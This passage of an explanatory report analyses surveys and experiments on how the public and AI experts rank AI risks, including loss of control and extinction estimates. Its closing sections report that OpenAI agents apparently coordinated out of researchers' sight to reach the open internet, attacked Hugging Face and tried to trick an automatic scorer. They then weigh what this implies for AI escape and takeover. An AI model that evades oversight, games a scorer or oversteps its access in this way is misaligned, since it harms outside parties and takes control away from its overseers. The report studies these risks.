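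The experiments also help explain why loss of control ranks low. Participants thought existential risks were less likely than immediate ones and AI less capable of causing them, but rated the impact of both about equally. This suggests that they doubted existential risks would happen more than they doubted the harm would be serious. The equal impact ratings are odd, because someone who pictured human extinction would presumably rate it above a wave of fake news. Some people may have treated the top of the scale as "very bad" and put both there.

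These questions did not ask people how worried they were, and they concerned catastrophes in general, not loss of control in particular.

The experiments don't settle whether existential warnings distract people from immediate risks outside a questionnaire. Participants answered soon after reading five headlines, whereas the objection is about months or years of coverage. Participants were also all asked about immediate risks, which reminded them of the problems that existential warnings supposedly make people forget. To test salience, researchers could ask an open question some days later, such as "What worries you about AI?", and count how many people still mentioned bias or job loss.

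The experiments also did not cover newspapers, funders or parliaments, where competition for attention may be stiffer. A newspaper has one front page, and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. If editors replace a story about biased hiring software with one about extinction, readers may hear less about the bias, even if the extinction story doesn't make them less concerned about it. Gilardi said in a University of Zurich press release that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". That is reasonable advice for people deciding what to worry about, but editors and committees still have to choose between topics.

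### A survey before and after a talk at Harvard

People might change their minds more after an hour of argument than after five headlines. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, which argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies this danger. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed the arguments for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised objections, and then took audience questions for 13 minutes.

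Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report an anonymous survey of the audience. Of about 180 people there, 89 completed it both before and after the event. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that nobody outside the AI companies did much to hold them back.

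The median answer rose from 40–60% before the event to 60–80% afterwards. The average, which the researchers calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because most people didn't change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. The biggest changes were among people who had heard little about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
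|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing before the event. The fall among experts comes from two people, so it is very weak evidence that experts found the objections more persuasive. The evidence for a difference between newcomers and people who already knew a great deal is stronger. People who know the arguments have presumably already taken them into account, so hearing them again has less effect.

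Kestin and Soares report odds of 3,734 to 1 for the overall rise. This figure compares two explanations of the 35 changed answers. In one, a change is equally likely to go up or down. In the other, it goes up with probability 29/35, the proportion they actually found:

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,700

The second explanation has an advantage because its probability was chosen to match the results. Even so, chance is a poor explanation for 29 rises and six falls. The calculation doesn't show what caused the rise, and the arguments are only one possible cause.

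The study had no control group, so its results can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the occasion. People had just spent an hour with a speaker who wanted them to take the danger seriously, and some may have given the answer he hoped for, even though their answers were anonymous. Sitting in a room full of worried people might also raise someone's estimate. To isolate the effect of the arguments, researchers could randomly assign half the audience to a talk on another subject and survey everyone again a month later. The later survey would also show whether the change lasts.

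The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters in a 2023 national poll with the same wording and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who chose to attend may have been more open to the argument than those who didn't, so their reaction is a poor guide to how the public would respond.

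Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some may have left early because they were unconvinced. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average rise across all 129 people who took the first survey would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4, which is rather modest for an hour of argument.

### Which messages people say would move them to act

Campaigners usually have less than an hour of anyone's attention, so they want to know which short messages work. To find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a politician, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions in the maxdiff format, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages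 each time.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups. They ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the youngest adults may be a little more receptive to them.

A computer chose at random which messages to show, but everyone saw a mixture of themes and there was no comparison group that saw no messages. The results therefore show which messages people preferred, but can't show whether any message changed their opinion of AI or led them to sign anything. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, so even though jobs was the most popular theme, it may not lead to much political action.

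Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages on a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made a person doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme. Better-written messages about existential risk might have been more persuasive, though perhaps not enough to overtake the messages about jobs.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why warnings of extinction fail to move people. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but the first seems the least convincing, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern death on a huge scale, yet people preferred them to messages about existential risk.

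The lack of a personal connection is a better explanation, since the AI fears that rank high tend to have a precedent. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that early campaigners against nuclear weapons had personal memories of the Second World War. A message about agents breaking into a real company might therefore be more persuasive than one about the end of humanity, but this survey could not test a message about the attack on Hugging Face, which happened nine months later.

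## What AI experts fear, and where they differ from the public

AI specialists know the arguments about loss of control far better than most people, but like the public, they tend to rank other dangers higher when they have to choose. They also disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are.

### Experts rate 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report how 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, the experts saw how others had answered and why, and could change their own ratings, for example if they had misread a definition. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, though it can't completely stop people from drifting towards the group's view.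 All three rounds were completed by 214 experts.

For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The experts did this once assuming no new safeguards ("business as usual") and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective ones. They also picked the three risks that concerned them most from the full list.

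| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic safeguards | Picked among top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | at most 21.6% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
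| False information spread inadvertently | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | at most 21.6% |
| AI misalignment | at most 3.44 | about 17% | 9% | at most 21.6% |

"At most" means the risk was outside the top five on that measure. The table leaves out two of the experts' most common concerns, deliberate disinformation (22.1%) and the loss of a shared sense of what is real (21.6%).

Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with people's, is the item closest to loss of control. "Dangerous capabilities" covers what a system is able to do, such as deceive people, help design weapons or spread copies of itself. It includes harm from accidents and from criminals who use those abilities, so the 21.6% who picked it were not all worried about AI escaping human control.

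Misalignment did not reach the top five for average severity or for concern, but experts gave it a greater chance of catastrophe than false information, which had a higher average severity. Both can be true because of how the average works:

average severity = 1×p₁ + 2×p₂ + 3×p₃ + 4×p₄ + 5×p₅

where each p is the probability of that level of harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that experts give one risk probabilities of 5%, 10%, 35%, 37% and 13% across the five levels, and another 15%, 20%, 25%, 23% and 17%. The first averages 3.43 and the second 3.07, although the second is more likely to end in catastrophe. Misalignment may be a risk of the second kind, which could easily come to little by 2030 but would be terrible if it didn't. The average may also hide a split between experts who consider a catastrophe quite likely and others who dismiss it. Saeri and colleagues list misalignment among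 the risks on which the experts disagreed most.

No risk clearly led when experts chose three main concerns, either. Just over a quarter chose weapons and cyberattacks, about twice the 12.5% that each of the 24 risks would have received if the choices had been spread evenly. As with the public, the ranking depended on the question. Overreliance on AI, which resembles the cognitive dependency that many Americans fear, ranked 20th for severity but eighth when experts chose their main concerns.

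The catastrophe figures may be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk who rated only the risks they knew about, and people who study a danger may judge it to be greater than others do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than those who don't. In the recruitment channels where the researchers could count invitations, 20% of invitees took part.

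The study also counts harm that can be repaired as a catastrophe. The botnet Amodei imagined, with damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, would qualify even if people shut it down within a month and repaired everything. The severity scale measures how large the harm is, not whether anyone can undo it, so it does little to help judge the fear of uncorrectable errors.

### Researchers' estimates of extinction

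AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asks about permanence more directly. Since 2016 it has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI venues. Its basic question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median answer to this question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, as Kestin and Soares note. The median means only that at least half of those asked said 5% or less, but Gizmodo presented it as a joint forecast in *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

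One version of the question asked about the same outcomes, but only if they resulted from people's inability to control advanced AI. Its median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the other versions, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. This is odd because failure to control AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the narrower question should not get a higher answer. Different researchers answered each version, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to picture.

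The next survey took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median answer to the basic question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial publication Portfolio.

The median doubled, while the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can change the median a lot. If 49% of researchers say 10% or more and the next highest answer is 5%, the median is 5%. If another 2% of researchers raise their answer to 10%, the median becomes 10%. In December 2024, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance when AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, so the median only just reached 10%. Researchers had probably become somewhat more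 worried, but not twice as worried.

The spread of answers is more informative than the median. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. The mean of 18.3% also makes it possible to work out roughly what the most worried quarter thought. If a, b, c and d are the average answers in each quarter, from least to most worried, then

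18.3 = (a + b + c + d) / 4

The averages for the three less worried quarters must lie between 0% and 1%, 1% and 10%, and 10% and 25%. Since the four quarters' averages add up to 73.2, the most worried quarter's average must be between about 37% (73.2 − 36) and 62% (73.2 − 11). That quarter therefore accounts for at least half of the overall mean. Very few researchers put the chance of disaster near the mean of 18%.

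### Who answers the researchers' surveys

AI Impacts sent the 2024 survey to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. Removing people invited by mistake left 1,580 respondents. The response rate in 2023 was 15%. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI might never have opened the survey.

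Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the 2023 results, found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but worried researchers could still have been keener to reply than unworried ones within every group. If the 90% who did not reply in 2024 were half as likely to give at least a 10% chance (an invented assumption), the share among everyone invited would be

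0.1 × 51% + 0.9 × 25.5% ≈ 28%

That would still be a lot of worried researchers, but no longer half of them.

The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because these companies now publish less in the venues that AI Impacts uses to find participants. Kestin and Soares suggest that career choice could lower the estimates, since someone who expects AI to end in disaster may decide not to work on it. They also think that knowing the technical difficulties could raise the estimates.

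### What researchers worry about most

The 2024 survey also asked how concerning various outcomes would be over the next 30 years. These are the shares of researchers who chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern, as reported by Portfolio:

- easier spread of false information, such as deepfakes: 83%
- large-scale manipulation of public opinion: 77%
- dangerous groups with powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian control of populations, and growing inequality: 69–72% each
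- a powerful AI with badly set goals: 46%

Nearly half is a high share for something critics call science fiction, but it is far below the share for deepfakes. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question.

Much like the public, many experts say loss of control worries them when asked about it, but few rank it first. Since these experts understand the technology, this is evidence that the public's low ranking does not come from ignorance. But existential risk is narrower than loss of control, and the two studies used different samples, so the drop from 46% to 3% exaggerates the effect of the question format.

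### Where experts and the public differ

AI experts and the public differ most in their general outlook. In a 2025 Pew Research Center comparison reported by Portfolio, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults.

Experts know more about what AI can do, but like heavy users of AI, they may have been hopeful about it from the start. The question was also about AI's overall effect, so the 39-point gap doesn't show that experts are less afraid of losing control. A researcher who expects cures and cheap energy, but also sees a 10% chance of extinction, could sincerely answer "positive".

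Many people seem to be gloomier about AI than experts are, even though they expect less progress. In a long-running forecasting project, ordinary people expected less progress than experts did in 71% of forecasts. For example, experts thought generative AI could assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%.

Experts have been more divided than the public about the pace of AI. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years. About 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one, whereas more than 60% of Americans told pollsters in 2026 that AI was moving too fast. The gap may have narrowed since the 2024 survey. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers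 in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, meaning work on the most advanced systems. The earlier survey asked about optimism rather than support for a slowdown, so comparing the two can't show how many researchers changed their minds.

Experts and the public agree more about who should act. Experts in the Delphi study considered users and the rest of the public the most vulnerable to AI risks, but held governments and the developers of general-purpose AI mainly responsible for dealing with those risks. Many Americans likewise want AI companies to be legally liable and the government to do more.

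### Why the experts disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the groups were estimating different things. The table adds figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and two results from forecasting tournaments that Saeri and colleagues cite.

| Outcome caused by AI | Who estimated it | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Expert panel, May–June 2026 | 2050 | 62% (median) |
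| Catastrophe through misalignment, under business as usual | Delphi experts, late 2025 | 2030 | about 17% (mean) |
| Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | AI researchers, December 2024 | No date | 10% (median) |
| Human extinction | Tournament forecasters | 2100 | about 3% |
| More than 800 million deaths | Tournament forecasters | 2030 | 0.01–0.35% |

Someone could hold several of these views at once. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, about the smallest event in the table. Their median estimate was 70%, higher than the experts' 62%. But Saeri and colleagues note that in earlier research, experts often gave much higher probabilities than superforecasters to extreme outcomes. The two groups seem to agree that AI will probably do serious damage, but disagree about whether that damage could become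 total.

Estimates also depend on what people assume governments and companies will do. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects personal estimates from September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% without a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, but only without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. A researcher who shares his view of the technology but expects governments to act might give a far lower number. The Delphi study shows a smaller effect of this kind. Its estimate for misalignment fell from about 17% to 9% when experts assumed pragmatic safeguards, though they may have imagined quite different safeguards, since the study left the details open.

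Other disagreements are about the technology itself. For an AI system to cause a permanent catastrophe by escaping control, somebody has to build one that is capable enough, it has to pursue harmful goals, and people have to fail to stop it. The overall probability is

P(capable) × P(harmful goals, if capable) × P(nobody stops it, if both)

Suppose one researcher puts these at 90%, 50% and 55%, and another at 50%, 20% and 10% (all figures invented). The first researcher's overall estimate is about 25% and the second's is 1%, which match the upper and lower quartiles of the answers researchers gave AI Impacts. Neither holds an extreme view on any one step, but their overall estimates differ by a factor of 25. Brooks and Russell disagreed mainly about harmful goals, while Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree more about whether careful developers could stop a dangerous system.

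Many researchers may not have settled views on such questions. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098. The definitions differ somewhat, but hardly enough to explain a 56-year gap, and those who ran the survey said they did not know why it was so large. If wording can change these forecasts by half a century, it can also change estimates of AI's dangers.

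### Why an expert's 10% is not a measured frequency

Experts can't calculate the chance that AI will cause human extinction from past cases, the way an insurer calculates the risk of a house fire. Geoffrey Hinton said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain* (2026). Saeri and colleagues similarly describe their percentages as summaries of what experts believe.

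Margins of error can make experts' average estimates look more reliable than they are. In the Delphi study, the 95% interval for a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. Adding experts would narrow that interval, but it would not correct the average if they all shared a mistaken assumption.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks for specific forecasts about AI and later measures how accurate they were, as Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* explains. A weather forecaster's probabilities can be checked in the same way, because it should rain on about one in ten of the days she gives a 10% chance. Accurate forecasts of next year's AI progress would be a reason to take someone more seriously, but they would not show that the person could predict a catastrophe with no precedent.

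The estimates can still help people decide what to do. One reader of Hanania's article argued that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same policies, because either is far too high. That seems right for modest precautions, such as better monitoring of agents. For a drastic measure like stopping AI development, the difference between 2% and 17% could matter a lot, and so could the benefits people would give up.

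### Whether the 2026 incidents bring catastrophe closer

Most of these surveys took place before OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Since then, some researchers have described loss of control as an immediate problem. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

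The case for this view starts with hundreds of agents coordinating to reach the open internet without the knowledge of the researchers running the test. OpenAI was slow to learn that the attackers were its own agents. It regained control largely because the agents were not capable enough, or not inclined, to resist once people understood the problem. Relying on that would be risky if the next agents are more capable and the monitoring is no faster. On this view, companies clearly must be able to notice and stop their own agents, even without an estimate of the chance of extinction.

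A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that it shows a path to catastrophe. The agents were mainly trying to trick an automatic scorer, not to stay free. To escape for good, they would have needed to keep running on computers their developers couldn't reach, obtain money or computing power for months, and outlast everyone trying to shut them down. They did none of these things. People also learn to respond better from the failures they contain, as when Hugging Face changed its alerts. Insider.gr's article, a Greek version of a Bloomberg piece, is more worried, concluding that AI will probably not kill everyone but that the odds remain disturbingly high.

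How far the incidents should change anyone's mind depends on how surprising they would be if AI were not heading for catastrophe. By Bayes' rule, the updated probability of such a path is

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

where p is the earlier probability, a is the chance of seeing incidents like these if the path exists, and b is the chance of seeing them if it doesn't. Suppose p is 10% and a is 90% (invented figures). Someone who always expected clumsy agents to break rules might put b at 60%, and should then raise their estimate only to about 14%. Someone who thought such incidents would be rare in a safe world might put b at 10%, and should raise theirs to 50%.

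Christiano and the sceptic could both be reasoning correctly, so more incidents of the same kind may not lead them to agree. The sceptic would find it harder to explain an attack in which agents hid copies of themselves and kept going after their developers tried to shut them down. Christiano's warning would be harder to defend if people reliably caught more capable agents within minutes for several years.
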